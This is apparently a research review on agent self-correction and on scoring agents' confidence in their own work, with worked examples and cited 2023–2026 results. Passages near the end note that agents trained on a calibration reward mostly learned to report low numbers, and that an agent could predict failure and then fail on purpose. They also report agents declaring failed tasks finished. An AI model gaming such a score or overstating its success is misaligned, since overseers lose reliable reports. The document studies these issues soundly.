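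Putting mistakes in the agent's own record avoids part of this problem, though it can make them strange in other ways. The false totals in Sinha and colleagues' histories came with no reasoning that could have produced them. Bu and colleagues used real errors, but these often came from another agent, and each history had to be converted into the format of the agent under test. They argue that the conversion doesn't affect comparisons of one agent at different delays. It could still affect comparisons between agents, because some formats may convert better than others.

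Their training experiments suggest that it matters whether people or agents made the errors. They trained a small model on 100,000 examples of desktop work, then replaced a tenth of these with examples of recognising and correcting errors. The model's recognition rate on GUI-RobustEval rose from 15.6% to 17.2% when people had made the errors, and to 26.6% when agents had. The agents' examples came from the same research group as the benchmark, which may have raised the second score, but the result is still a reason to doubt that errors invented by people are a good substitute for those agents make.

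The overall detection rate also depends on the mix of planted faults. *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (Iannillo, Owotogbe and colleagues, 2026) based its mix on problems that people had reported in 1,774 public collections of software tools for agents. About 71% were explicit errors, 19% were wrong or malformed results without an error message, and the rest were delays or tools that never responded. If a fifth of faults are quiet and the others loud, Kraishan's rates imply that quiet faults make up just over half of those that agents miss. The true share is probably higher, because people can report a wrong result only if they notice it.

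How long a fault lasts matters at least as much. In Iannillo and colleagues' mix, 91% of faults were permanent, and the average score for completing tasks fell from 8.08 to 3.23 out of 10. A model with 120 billion parameters did not keep a larger share of its normal score than one with 20 billion. Kraishan's faults occurred only once and mostly left the end state intact. But a permanent fault can make a task impossible, and counting an agent's report of the problem as a failure to recover would then penalise the best response available.

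A more direct test of self-detection would take errors from an agent's own runs, restart the agent shortly after each one with its original reasoning in place, and mix in restarts from points where nothing had gone wrong. The errors would be natural, the point where each began would be known, and the error-free restarts would provide a false-alarm rate. However, the test would still include only errors that annotators had found.

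## Testing whether noticing or repairing is the weaker step

Researchers can use the same restarts to find out whether the agent fails at noticing errors or at repairing them, by varying what they tell it when it resumes. Ordinary runs, such as those Duan and colleagues annotated, can't show this.

### The hint experiment

Suppose an agent is writing a quarterly sales report. At step 12 it opens last year's spreadsheet by mistake, and by step 20 the wrong figures are in three tables. Researchers restart the agent several times from its state at step 20. They may tell it only to continue, or they may tell it that an earlier step contains an error, that the error is at step 12, or that it opened last year's file.

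A version in which the researchers have already corrected the figures is also useful, because it shows how often the agent finishes the task once the error is gone. That rate is roughly the highest that any hint could produce.

The table gives invented results for five agents, each restarted on 100 tasks that contain an error. The numbers are completed tasks.

| Agent | No hint | Error exists | Location | Description | Error already fixed | Weakest step |
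|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 65 | 68 | 70 | 75 | Noticing |
| B | 20 | 25 | 65 | 70 | 75 | Finding the place |
| C | 20 | 24 | 28 | 68 | 75 | Seeing what is wrong |
| D | 20 | 22 | 25 | 28 | 75 | Repairing |
| E | 20 | 22 | 25 | 28 | 30 | The rest of the task |

The largest jump between neighbouring columns marks the weakest step. Agents D and E look identical until the last column because hints barely help either of them. In the last column, where someone else fixes the error, D finishes most tasks but E still usually fails. Without that column, a researcher would wrongly conclude that E is bad at repairs.

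The experiment also needs a control in which the researchers report an error to an agent that hasn't made one. Suppose agent A normally completes 80 of 100 error-free tasks. If it still completes 78 after a false report, it probably checks its work, finds nothing and carries on. If it completes only 50, it may be redoing its work whenever it is told of an error, in which case some of its gain on the flawed tasks came from starting over. If one run in five contained an error, warning such an agent in every run would do more harm than good, rescuing about 9 runs in 100 and spoiling 24.

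For the location hint, the equivalent placebo is to name the wrong step.

The no-hint condition has to be a fresh run, because agents sometimes succeed on a second attempt by luck. In *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (2026), simply rerunning flagged runs from a checkpoint rescued 16% of them. Counting the original failures as the no-hint result would therefore overstate how much the hints help.

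### Finding and fixing errors in reasoning

Much of the pessimism about self-correction goes back to experiments on short reasoning problems. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked models to answer a question, review the answer, and answer again. GPT-4's accuracy on grade-school mathematics fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after one review and 89.0% after two. GPT-3.5's accuracy on commonsense questions fell from 75.8% to 38.1% after one review.

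The GPT-4 result is better evidence about false alarms than about missed errors. The model had answered 191 of the 200 questions correctly, so the review could improve at most nine answers and could spoil all the others. For a model this accurate, a request to review its work mostly tests how it reacts to being asked. *Are You Sure?* (2023) likewise found that models performed worse after a user challenged their answers.

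*LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them* (Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues, 2023) tested finding and fixing errors separately. It used step-by-step solutions that PaLM 2 had written to problems such as sorting words alphabetically, with the first wrong step, if any, labelled. GPT-4, the best of five models at finding errors, identified the first wrong step or correctly said there was none 52.9% of the time.

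The repair test returned PaLM 2 to the step containing the error and had it continue from there. This corrected between 18% and 44% of the wrong answers, depending on the task. Returning to a random step corrected between 5% and 22%, so knowing the error's location raised the correction rate by about 7 to 24 percentage points.

Tyen and colleagues concluded that finding mistakes is the main bottleneck. Their results show that telling PaLM 2 which step contains the mistake helps, but on every task more than half of the wrong answers stayed wrong even after it returned to that exact step. The software also did part of the repair by discarding the faulty step and sampling up to eight replacements to get a different one.

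Telling a model where its error is tests repair fairly only if the location is correct. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (Li, 2026) gave three older models their own guesses about where their mathematical errors were. With these hints, GPT-3.5 corrected 26 of 168 errors, down from 45, and Claude 3 Haiku corrected 19 of 148, down from 43. A DeepSeek model corrected 8 of 30, up from 5, although the paper's abstract reports that the hints hurt all three models. A wrong guess could easily misdirect a model, so the drops are weak evidence of how well it could repair an error it had correctly located.

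Li also found that models can correct errors without recognising them. Claude 3 Haiku identified only 10% of its wrong answers as wrong, but corrected 29% when asked to verify its work. Solving the problem again may be enough to correct an error.

### Errors a model could fix but doesn't

In *Self-Correction Bench*, Tsui (2025) looked for errors that models know how to correct but leave alone. He planted the same error either in the model's own answer or in the user's message, then measured how often the model still reached the right answer. His "blind spot" is the relative drop in success rate when the error is in the model's answer instead of the user's message. For example, a model that succeeds 80% of the time when the error is in the user's message and 28% when it is in its own answer has a blind spot of 65%.

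Across 14 models without reasoning training, the blind spot averaged 64.5%. Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced it by 89%. "Wait" doesn't identify the mistake, so these models, like agent A in the table, could mostly fix the errors and only needed a prompt to reconsider. However, Tsui's main tests contained only wrong answers, so they don't measure how often "Wait" would make a model abandon a correct one.

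Models did much worse on errors that models had made naturally. When Tsui took errors that models had left uncorrected and presented them as the user's, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. The models may have lacked the knowledge to catch some of the rest. Planted errors are probably easier to catch because the model wouldn't have made them itself.

Reasoning models had little or no blind spot in Tsui's tests. Their training data contains many phrases such as "Wait" and "Hold on", which are rare in ordinary data. When Tsui trained a small Llama model on 5,306 examples that included such corrections, its blind spot shrank by 76%.

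Reasoning models may still be poor at checking finished work. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) reports that as models get stronger, they become less useful for checking their own solutions and more useful for checking solutions from other model families. Models tend to favour solutions that resemble their own reasoning, and reasoning training can make this worse. The two findings are compatible because if a reasoning model fixes its slips as it works, the errors left in its final answer will mostly be ones that still look right to it.

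*ReFlect* (Huang, 2026, a different Huang) gives a more recent example of empty self-checking. Two models with about 70 billion parameters had to stop every three steps and go through a checklist about their own work. Of 100 reflections audited, 90 were stock phrases reporting no problems, and the reflections changed one answer in 120 runs. In a wider comparison, many kinds of model-based checks accepted 76% to 98% of wrong answers. Both models date from 2024 and neither is a reasoning model, so this confirms the old finding for older models but is weak evidence about current ones.

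The 2023 finding therefore applies more narrowly. Models still seem to gain little from rereading a finished answer, but reasoning models can correct errors as they work.

### Giving hints to agents

Hu and colleagues ran most of the hint experiment on computer-use agents. They restored 2,250 flawed states from 619 failed runs and restarted each agent from its own failures, once with each type of hint. The location hint gave the step, the application and the type of error, so it also included part of the description. The table shows how often the three strongest agents then completed the task. The combined row is calculated from the published counts.

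| Agent | Flawed states | No hint | Error exists | Location and type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.5 | 69 | 21.7% | 27.5% | 42.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 139 | 23.7% | 30.2% | 41.0% |
| Kimi-K3 | 175 | 12.0% | 18.3% | 31.4% |
| Combined | 383 | 18.0% | 24.3% | 36.8% |

Telling the agents that an error existed raised their recovery rate only a little, and chance could explain much of that gain because the 383 states come from only 137 failed runs. Telling them where the error was doubled the rate, but they still failed from 63% of the states. Three weaker agents almost never recovered, even when told the location.

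Different hints helped with different kinds of error. When agents took over immediately after the error, they recovered from 33 execution errors, such as clicks in the wrong place, whichever hint they had. Telling them that an error existed led to 15 more recoveries, 13 of them from perception errors, such as misreading a value. Telling them where the error was led to another 23, 19 of them from planning errors. Without a hint, agents recovered from no planning errors. This pattern fits the distinction between slips and mistakes.

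Errors that began in one application and spread to another provide some of the clearest evidence that repair is hard. Without a hint, agents went back to the original application in 33% of runs. That rose to 39% when they knew an error existed and 93% when they knew where it was. But in every condition, agents recovered in only about one in ten of the runs where they went back.

Hu and colleagues conclude that finding the error is the main problem in diagnosis, and that repair remains a severe problem afterwards. The experiment can't fully support the claim about repair because it has no condition in which the error is already fixed. They used only tasks that the agent had failed in all three attempts, and counted a recovery only if the finished work met every requirement. An agent that repaired the error and then failed at something else, as agent E did, would therefore not have counted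 as recovering. The experiment also had no placebo, so we don't know how many correct runs the warnings would have spoiled.

A rough calculation suggests that noticing and repairing limited the three stronger agents about equally. Without hints, they recognised that something was wrong in about 33% of cases and recovered in 18%. If they had recovered every time they recognised a problem, their recovery rate would have been between about 33% and 51%, depending on how many of their existing recoveries involved recognition. That range is close to or above the 37% they achieved when they knew where the error was. The calculation probably makes their repairs look slightly worse than they were, because it counts any later failure as a failure of repair.

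Training results also suggest that noticing an error isn't enough to recover from it. Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, one of the weaker agents, recognised a problem in 113 of its 571 flawed states but recovered in only two. After Hu and colleagues trained it on 8,577 examples of successful recovery, it recognised a problem in about 182 states and recovered in 59. The same amount of training on ordinary successful runs left its recovery rate unchanged.

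Agents may be capable of more repairs than they attempt. *Lost in Recovery* (Bang, Park and colleagues, 2026) tested agents that started from a state that had drifted off course. Some carried on with the task, while others received instructions to restore an earlier state, along with a picture of it and some context. The instructions raised the rate of successful restoration more than tenfold. The rate without them must have been below 10%, but that is partly because the scoring required a return to the earlier state, so an agent that fixed the problem from where it was would not have counted.

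Bang and colleagues' hint also gave the agent more help than a description of the error would have, because it showed the correct state. Agents that can restore a state they have been shown may still struggle when they have to work out the correct state themselves.

A system that detects faults automatically still needs good ways to repair them. *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* reports a test of one such system on 25 runs with five kinds of planted fault. The system attempted a repair after all 21 alarms about the agent's behaviour, but retrying fixed only one kind of fault, in which the agent had drifted from its goal.

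There is therefore little evidence that noticing errors is a bigger obstacle than repairing them on long computer tasks. The evidence is better for short problems with planted errors, where a single word can prompt a model to correct itself. On long tasks, finding the source of an error matters more than knowing that one exists, and agents often fail even when they know the source.

### New information or a fresh look

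An outside check can help by supplying information the agent didn't have, such as test results, or by providing a review of the same work without the agent's assumptions. To separate these effects, researchers can compare an agent's review of its own work with reviews by the same model in a new session, by a different model, and by the same model with test results.

Huang and colleagues provide a fairly clean measure of how much new information helps. They compared letting the model decide for itself whether to keep its answer with using the correct answer to stop the process as soon as the model was right. With up to two rounds of review, GPT-4 scored 89.0% when it decided for itself and 97.5% when the researchers stopped it, while GPT-3.5 scored 74.7% and 84.3%. The model was never told where an error was, and much of the benefit came from keeping it from changing answers that were already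 right.

Real tests and compilers are less reliable than an answer key, and they help only with what they check. In *ReFlect*, a program rejected badly formed code changes and made the model try again. Across six models, this raised a score for well-formed changes from 0% to between 82% and 87%, but the score didn't measure whether the changes fixed the bug.

*ReFlect* also found that running Python code on mathematics and finance problems raised the two older models' average score from 18.7% to 28.0%, while model-based checks barely helped. The code was solving the problems, so the gain may have come from making fewer errors in the first place rather than from outside checks.

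When an agent runs a test it wrote itself, it gets new information about what its program does, but the agent also chose the expected result. *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents* (2026) warns that a wrong expected result can misdirect the repair. An agent that misunderstood the task could also write a program and a test that are wrong in the same way, and the test would pass.

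Starting a new session seems to do little by itself to improve a model's review of its own work. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, had models review 30 pieces of code and writing containing 150 planted errors, and scored the reviews with F1, which rises with errors found and falls with false alarms. The model that had written the material scored 27.1% when reviewing it in the same session and 28.6% in a new one, a difference that chance could easily explain. *Cross-Context Review* (Song, 2026) reports on the same reviews, so it isn't separate evidence.

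A second model found some errors that the first had missed. One review by the original model in a new session and one by GPT-5.4 together found 85 of the 150 errors, while two new-session reviews by the original model found 64. But GPT-5.4 found 64 in a single review, so it may simply have been the better reviewer. Two reviews by GPT-5.4 found almost as many errors as the mixed pair, and the difference wasn't statistically significant.

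These results are tentative because Song couldn't verify many of the original model's reviews against raw output, and the automatic scoring could credit a reviewer for pointing to the right line without identifying the error. But even the best combination missed more than 40% of the errors.

Some of the benefit of a second opinion may also come from having more attempts. Huang and colleagues had several copies of GPT-3.5 debate mathematics problems, which raised accuracy from 76.7% to 83.0% after nine responses. A majority vote among nine separate answers, with no model criticising another, raised it to 88.2%.

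This evidence only partly supports the claim that agents fall short more because they check their own work badly than because nothing around them checks it. Agents gain little from rereading their own reasoning and more from an outside verdict, but an agent with tools can often get outside information itself. In the booking test by He and colleagues, for example, most of the agents that relied on the airline system's false report hadn't looked at the booking first. For agents like these, a better self-check would mean looking at the booking again, which rereading their own reasoning can't replace.

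## How to score an agent's confidence in its own work

An agent may suspect a problem without mentioning it, as some of Kraishan's reasoning models may have done. Researchers can instead ask the agent directly how likely it is to succeed, then compare its answers with the outcomes of many runs.

### Asking for a probability

The best time to ask an agent how confident it is depends on the decision the answer will inform. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) asked at several points on 100 coding tasks. They asked before the work began, when the answer could help someone decide whether to give the task to an agent. They asked again after 25%, 50% and 75% of the steps, when it could inform whether to stop the run, and once the code was finished, when it could inform whether a person should review it.

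A live system can't ask an agent for its confidence exactly 25% of the way through a run, because nobody knows yet how long the run will be. Asking at fixed step numbers is easier to repeat, but only longer runs reach the later steps. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) therefore scores each checkpoint separately. In its experiments, combining the checkpoints hid overconfidence that appeared only late in the runs.

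Kaddour and colleagues questioned a separate copy of the model that had done the work. The copy could read files but couldn't run tests. Using a separate copy keeps the questions out of the working agent's context, but it measures how well a model judges a record of the work, which may differ from what the agent noticed while working. To test the working agent, researchers can duplicate its session partway through, question the duplicate and then discard it, so that the original continues without having seen the questions.

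The question put to the agent should name one event that someone can check, such as whether the hidden tests will pass. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, had agents estimate at every step whether the whole attempt would succeed. Whether the current step is correct is a different question, because an agent can be rightly confident in its next click during an attempt that is already bound to fail.

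The answer format matters too. In *Beyond 0–100*, Dai and Wang (2026) asked six models for their confidence from 0 to 100, and each model's three most common numbers made up 78% to 92% of its answers. Models may also give no usable number. Hathidara's software recorded a missing answer as 50%, and in one shopping test the untrained model gave a valid answer only 8% of the time. Its recorded confidence predicted success no better than chance, but this is weak evidence about its judgement, because the software had filled in 50% for almost every step.

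Researchers can measure an agent's confidence from its choices or its token probabilities, as well as by asking it for a number. In *MIRROR*, Wang (2026) let models bet points on their answers, decline questions, choose the easier of two questions or hand the work to a tool. In *Agentic Confidence Calibration*, Zhang, Xiong and Wu (2026) used the probabilities a model assigned to the tokens it wrote. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that stated numbers and token probabilities measure different things.

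### Deciding which runs succeeded

A test or judge independent of the agent has to decide whether each run succeeded, and the agent must not see the verdict before it reports its confidence. Coding benchmarks can use hidden tests. Zhang and colleagues used another model as the judge, and its verdicts matched those of human experts on 90% to 95% of a sample. Errors at that rate matter when confidence is high. Suppose an agent reports 98% confidence and succeeds 98% of the time. A judge that is wrong 5% of the time would put the success rate at about 93% and make the agent look overconfident.

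Scoring errors that affect some models more than others can also change their ranking. *Do LLMs Know What They Know?* (Cacioli, 2026) scored factual answers by automatic text matching. The software missed 53% of one model's correct answers and 26% of another's, because it often failed to recognise a correct answer inside a longer sentence. Earlier versions of the paper reported that the least accurate of four models had the most informative confidence. After Cacioli corrected the scoring, that model fell to third.

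### Three scores for the same 100 runs

Calibration is how closely stated confidence matches the actual success rate. A well-calibrated agent succeeds in 80% of the runs where it states 80% confidence. Discrimination is how well confidence separates successes from failures, whatever the average confidence.

Suppose two agents each attempt 100 tasks and complete 40. Agent A reports a confidence of 0.8 on every task. Agent B reports 0.9 on 40 tasks, of which it completes 30, and 0.3 on the other 60, of which it completes 10.

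The expected calibration error measures only calibration. It is the average gap between mean confidence and success rate across groups of runs with similar confidence, weighted by group size. Agent A has one group, with a gap of 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.40. Agent B has a gap of 0.15 in its high-confidence group and 0.133 in its low-confidence group, so its calibration error is 0.4 × 0.15 + 0.6 × 0.133 = 0.14.

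The Brier score is the average squared difference between confidence and outcome, with success counted as 1 and failure as 0. Lower is better:

Agent A: (40 × 0.2² + 60 × 0.8²) / 100 = 0.40

Agent B: (30 × 0.1² + 10 × 0.9² + 10 × 0.7² + 50 × 0.3²) / 100 = 0.178

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures only discrimination. It is the chance that a randomly chosen success has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counting as half. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. Agent A has the same confidence in every run, so it scores 0.5. Agent B's 40 successes and 60 failures form 2,400 pairs. The success has the higher confidence in 1,500 pairs and ties in 800, so the score is (1,500 + 400) / 2,400 = 0.79.

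The table also shows the agents after recalibration, which replaces each stated confidence with the success rate of the runs that received it. The last column is calculated for a reviewer who has time to check 60 runs and starts with those given the lowest confidence.

| Agent | Expected calibration error | Brier score | AUROC | Failures found in 60 checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, always 0.8 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 36 on average |
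| A, recalibrated to 0.4 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.50 | 36 on average |
| B, 0.9 or 0.3 | 0.14 | 0.178 | 0.79 | 50 |
| B, recalibrated to 0.75 or 0.17 | 0 | 0.158 | 0.79 | 50 |

After recalibration, agent A is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence scores are useless for choosing which runs to check. Agent B is less well calibrated, but a reviewer using its confidence scores would find 50 of the 60 failures. The Brier score ranks the two correctly because it depends on both properties. Lin and colleagues describe how to break it into parts. For any set of runs with a 40% success rate, the score is 0.24 plus a penalty for poor calibration, minus a credit for separating successes from failures. This gives 0.24 + 0.16 − 0 for agent A before recalibration and about 0.24 + 0.02 − 0.08 for agent B.

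A new prompt can also improve calibration without making the agent better at telling working code from faulty code. Kaddour and colleagues told the reviewing copy of GPT-5.2-Codex to look for bugs before giving its estimate. Its calibration error fell from 0.42 to 0.30, but its confidence dropped almost as much on working code (0.11) as on faulty code (0.12). Rescaling the original estimates reduced the error to 0.01. For Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, confidence dropped more on faulty code, as it would if the prompt helped them find bugs, but the differences weren't statistically significant.

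### How many runs a test needs

With 100 runs, the 95% confidence interval for agent B's AUROC is roughly 0.71 to 0.87. That is narrow enough to show that the agent's confidence is informative, but often too wide to compare two agents or two ways of asking for confidence. Kaddour and colleagues measured an AUROC of 0.62 when GPT-5.2-Codex gave its confidence before the task and 0.58 when it did so afterwards, each with an interval about 0.25 wide. If the two measurements were independent, a gap that small would need around 1,900 tasks to be statistically significant.

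Small samples also inflate the expected calibration error, since chance alone produces gaps between confidence and accuracy within each group. A perfectly calibrated agent whose 100 answers were spread evenly over ten groups would still score about 0.10. The Brier score avoids this because it needs no groups.

Answers from the same run share one outcome, so a thousand answers from 50 runs are much closer to 50 observations than to a thousand. Hathidara accounts for this in the live experiments by resampling whole tasks to calculate confidence intervals.

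### Scoring whether an agent notices each error

A probability of success applies to a whole run. To score how well an agent notices errors at individual steps, researchers can use signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study how people perceive faint signals. Researchers compare the detection rate, called the hit rate, with the false-alarm rate, which is how often the agent reports a problem on a correct step. The theory assumes that every step gives the agent some evidence of a problem, usually more when the step is wrong, and that the agent reports a problem when the evidence passes a threshold.

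An agent can raise its hit rate just by lowering its threshold. Sensitivity, written d′, removes this effect by measuring how far apart the evidence for wrong and correct steps is, in standard deviations:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

Here z converts a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 90% becomes 1.28. An agent that flags 60% of wrong steps and 10% of correct ones has a d′ of 1.53, and so does one that flags 90% and 40%. They are equally good at telling wrong steps from correct ones, but the second flags steps far more readily. If 2% of steps are wrong, then over 1,000 steps the first agent catches 12 of the 20 errors and raises 98 false alarms, while the second catches 18 and raises 392. A report therefore needs to include both rates as well as d′.

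Kraishan's agents reported a problem in 91.3% of trials with a loud fault, 58.8% with a quiet one and 26.8% with no fault. These rates give a d′ of about 1.98 for loud faults and 0.84 for quiet ones.

Both figures are rough because they depend on the 26.8% baseline, which comes from 306 trials on just 24 tasks and has a 95% interval of 17.8% to 36.5%. Over that range, d′ for quiet faults could be anywhere from 0.57 to 1.15, even if the hit rate were exact. If the AI judge's mistakes were random, they would also pull all the rates towards 50% and make d′ too low.

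The rates also combine six models, which may have different thresholds. Averaging the two imaginary agents above gives a hit rate of 75% and a false-alarm rate of 25%, for a d′ of 1.35, although each agent's d′ is 1.53. The gap between loud and quiet faults is more reliable than either figure alone, because both calculations subtract the same baseline.

### Separating self-knowledge from ability

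Research on human metacognition, or people's knowledge of their own thinking, separates bias (how confident people are overall) from sensitivity (how well they can tell their right answers from their wrong ones). A person who is sure of everything and a person who doubts everything differ in bias but may have the same sensitivity. Sensitivity depends on how good someone is at the task. *How to measure metacognition* gives the extreme case of a person who guesses on a two-choice task. Half of the answers are right by luck, so the person can't know which ones.

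Meta-d′ adjusts for this. It is the d′ that an ideal observer would need on the original task to produce the person's confidence ratings. Dividing it by the person's real d′ gives the M-ratio. A ratio of 1 means the ratings reflect all the information available from the task, and 0 means they reflect none.

In *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI*, Servajean and Servajean (2026) applied meta-d′ to GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Mistral-Medium-2508 on three two-choice tasks, such as judging whether a sentence came from speech or writing. The M-ratios ranged from about 0.65 to 0.90. AUROC mostly followed how well the models did the tasks, and in one comparison it ranked two results in the opposite order to the M-ratio.

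The method fits most agent work badly. Cacioli argues that meta-d′ has no clear meaning for open-ended questions, because the model isn't choosing between two alternatives. If researchers treat "correct" and "incorrect" as the alternatives, they calculate d′ and meta-d′ from the same table of confidence and correctness, which forces the ratio of meta-d′ to d′ close to 1. Cacioli made this mistake in an earlier version of the paper. The objection also seems to apply to Dai and Wang, who used meta-d′ to argue that a 0–20 scale works better than a 0–100 scale. Their finding that models favour a few numbers doesn't depend on meta-d′.

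Cacioli instead measures the share of uncertainty about success that the confidence ratings remove. This is about 26% for agent B and zero for agent A. Four small models answering trivia questions scored between 15% and 30%. The measure works for any task with a right or wrong outcome, although small samples inflate it.

Meta-d′ could still suit tests in which researchers restart an agent from states with and without an error and ask whether something has gone wrong, because the agent then faces a two-choice question. But Servajean and Servajean used at least 10,000 trials for each estimate. Even the ratio measures vary somewhat with task difficulty, according to *A comprehensive assessment of current methods for measuring metacognition*.

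### Good scores without self-knowledge

An agent can score well just by knowing which tasks are hard. Suppose it completes 80% of easy tasks and 20% of hard ones, and always reports a confidence of 0.8 on easy tasks and 0.2 on hard ones. With equal numbers of each, it is perfectly calibrated and has an AUROC of 0.80, slightly better than agent B's. But it gives every attempt at a task the same number, so its confidence can't show which attempts went wrong. Its scores are useful for deciding which tasks to delegate, but they don't measure whether it notices its errors.

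Evaluators need several attempts at each task to tell whether an agent's confidence reflects the task's difficulty or the success of a particular attempt. Hathidara compared successful and failed attempts at the same task by a 7-billion-parameter model in the household simulation ALFWorld. Over the first three steps, the model's confidence had an AUROC of 0.83 for ranking tasks but only 0.61 for ranking attempts at the same task. The second figure is based on only 20 tasks, because it excludes tasks that the model always completed or always failed.

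An agent's confidence can also seem to reflect self-knowledge when it only tracks the step number. Failed runs often continue until they hit a step limit, so late steps mostly belong to failures. In Hathidara's recorded runs, a predictor that used only the step number and the length of the agent's output did better than the trained agent's confidence in two of three environments. Comparing confidence scores from the same step number removes this advantage. Late scores can also be easier to get right, because the agent may already have seen whether it succeeded. *Last Step Matters* (2026) cites an ALFWorld experiment in which confidence at the final step had an AUROC of 0.913, compared with 0.783 for average confidence over the run.

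Good calibration at every step doesn't guarantee a good forecast for the whole run. Lin and colleagues give the example of two steps that each succeed only if the same coin flip lands heads. A confidence of 0.5 is right for each step, and multiplying the two confidences predicts a 25% chance that both succeed, but the real chance is 50%. If one step needs heads and the other needs tails, the real chance is zero.

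### When confidence changes the outcome

Stating its confidence can change what a model does next. Theron (2026), in *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens, but Fail to Self-Monitor*, had four small models solve mathematics problems and state their confidence after each step, then edited the numbers. The models reached the right answer more often when a wrong step carried a confidence of 10% instead of 95% (by 3.7 to 22.5 percentage points), but less often when a correct step did (by 3.5 to 18.1 points). A model that doubts correct work may therefore spoil it and appear to have predicted its own failure. Evaluators can avoid this by asking for the confidence in a duplicate of the session.

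If a monitor inserted these doubts automatically, the share of its warnings that would have to be right for the gains to outweigh the damage ranges from 36% to 67%, depending on the model. Even a monitor that predicts failure well may not help much. *From Uncertainty to Action* (2026) reports that when confidence signals triggered corrections, those with a higher AUROC for detecting failure didn't lead to larger improvements. One possible reason is that the runs most likely to fail are also the hardest to rescue.

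Training an agent on the score creates a different problem, because the agent can improve its score by giving low numbers when most runs fail. Hathidara rewarded agents for completing ALFWorld tasks and for a good Brier score. The calibration error over all steps fell from 0.42 to between 0.05 and 0.12, depending on the version of the reward. But only 5.7% of steps belonged to successful runs, and the agents had mostly learned to give low numbers. Their Brier scores were between 0.044 and 0.054, while answering 5.7% every time would score about 0.054. The agents became better at recognising early which tasks they would fail, but not detectably better at telling a good attempt from a bad one at the same task. In TextWorld, a set of text-based games, an agent trained the same way got better at telling attempts apart, but only in its first few steps.

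An agent with this kind of reward could also improve its score by predicting failure and then failing on purpose. Hathidara found no sign of this in ALFWorld, where the success rate stayed near 20%. Still, anyone testing a trained agent should use tasks it wasn't trained on, and report both its success rate and the score it would get by always giving the same confidence.

### Testing whether confidence drops at an error

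Theron also tested whether a model's confidence falls when it makes an error. Another model, Claude Opus 5.5, found the first wrong step in each solution without seeing the confidence figures. In a check on solutions that people had already labelled, it identified the exact step in 85 of 100 flawed solutions and passed 97 of 100 sound ones. Theron then compared the change in confidence at each error with the change at the same step number in correct attempts at the same problem.

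Llama-3.1-8B lowered its confidence by at least 10 points at 8.7% of first errors and 4.1% of the matching correct steps. If each drop counts as reporting an error, d′ is about 0.38. The other three models lowered their confidence this much at fewer than 2% of errors.

A version for agents would start with several attempts at each task. Without seeing the confidence figures, annotators would mark where each error began and pair it with a point of similar progress in an error-free attempt, rather than the same step number, because agents take different routes. The researchers would then ask the agent, in copies of the session, how likely the run is to succeed just before the error, just after it and several steps later. If confidence falls after errors but stays level at the matching points, the agent has probably noticed something. If it falls equally at both, the agent is just becoming more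 doubtful as it works.

The later questions allow for mistakes that become evident only from subsequent results. Annotators should therefore also mark when the first evidence of a mistake appeared and whether it was an error message, so that the researchers can separately count the mistakes that error messages revealed.

If confidence dropped at 30% of errors and 10% of matching points, a test with about 60 errors and 60 matching points would have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Detecting a difference as small as Llama's would take about 440 of each.

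## How well agents judge their own work

Agents tend to greatly overestimate how well they have done. On coding tasks, they predicted success at least twice as often as they achieved it. In other tests, many declared nearly every task finished, including the ones they had failed. It is harder to establish whether they can tell a good attempt from a bad one.

### Predicted and actual success on coding tasks

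Kaddour and colleagues had three models attempt 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a collection of software problems whose solutions change an average of 107 lines across about four files. A fresh copy of the same model estimated each attempt's chance of success, and the researchers compared these estimates with the results. The table shows the average estimates. The figures for "before" and "looking for bugs" come from the published gaps between estimate and outcome.

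| Model | Actual success | Before | 25% through | 50% through | 75% through | After | After, looking for bugs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 70% | 67% | 63% | 47% | 73% | 61% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 99% | 87% | 80% | 67% | 77% | 62% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 64% | 58% | 37% | 17% | 61% | 47% |

Once the code was finished, the copies predicted success rates of 73%, 77% and 61%, against true rates of 35%, 22% and 27%. With 100 tasks, the true rates are uncertain by only about nine points either way, so chance can't explain gaps this wide. Gemini 3 Pro was the most extreme. Before starting work, it put its chance of success at 99% on average, so its estimates could barely distinguish harder tasks from easier ones.

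Predicting each model's average success rate for every task would have been more accurate than using the model's own estimates. GPT-5.2-Codex succeeded on 35% of tasks, and predicting 35% every time would have earned a Brier score of 0.23 (lower is better). The model's own estimates, made before or after the work, scored 0.31 at best. The constant prediction would have scored 0.17 for Gemini 3 Pro and 0.20 for Claude Opus 4.5, compared with 0.51 and 0.26 for those models' best estimates.

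The estimates may still have carried a little information about which attempts had failed. On finished code, the AUROC was 0.58 for GPT-5.2-Codex, 0.51 for Gemini 3 Pro and 0.55 for Claude Opus 4.5, where 0.5 is chance. Estimates made before the work did slightly better, at 0.62, 0.53 and 0.64 respectively, even though the copy had no solution to look at. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that seeing a plausible patch makes the copy more confident. For a task involving a dark-mode setting in the browser qutebrowser, the copy's initial estimate was a 45% chance of success, because of uncertainty about the option's name in the underlying software. The estimate rose to 82% after the copy was shown a sensible-looking patch, but the patch failed.

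That explanation is reasonable, but the differences it explains may not be real. Of the seven confidence intervals published for these scores and the bug-hunting version's, only one excludes 0.5, and only narrowly. It is well established that these three models are overconfident, but how well they tell good code from bad is almost entirely unknown.

Asking several models didn't help. In 87% of cases, all three agreed beforehand on whether a task would succeed, but they were right in only 13% of those cases.

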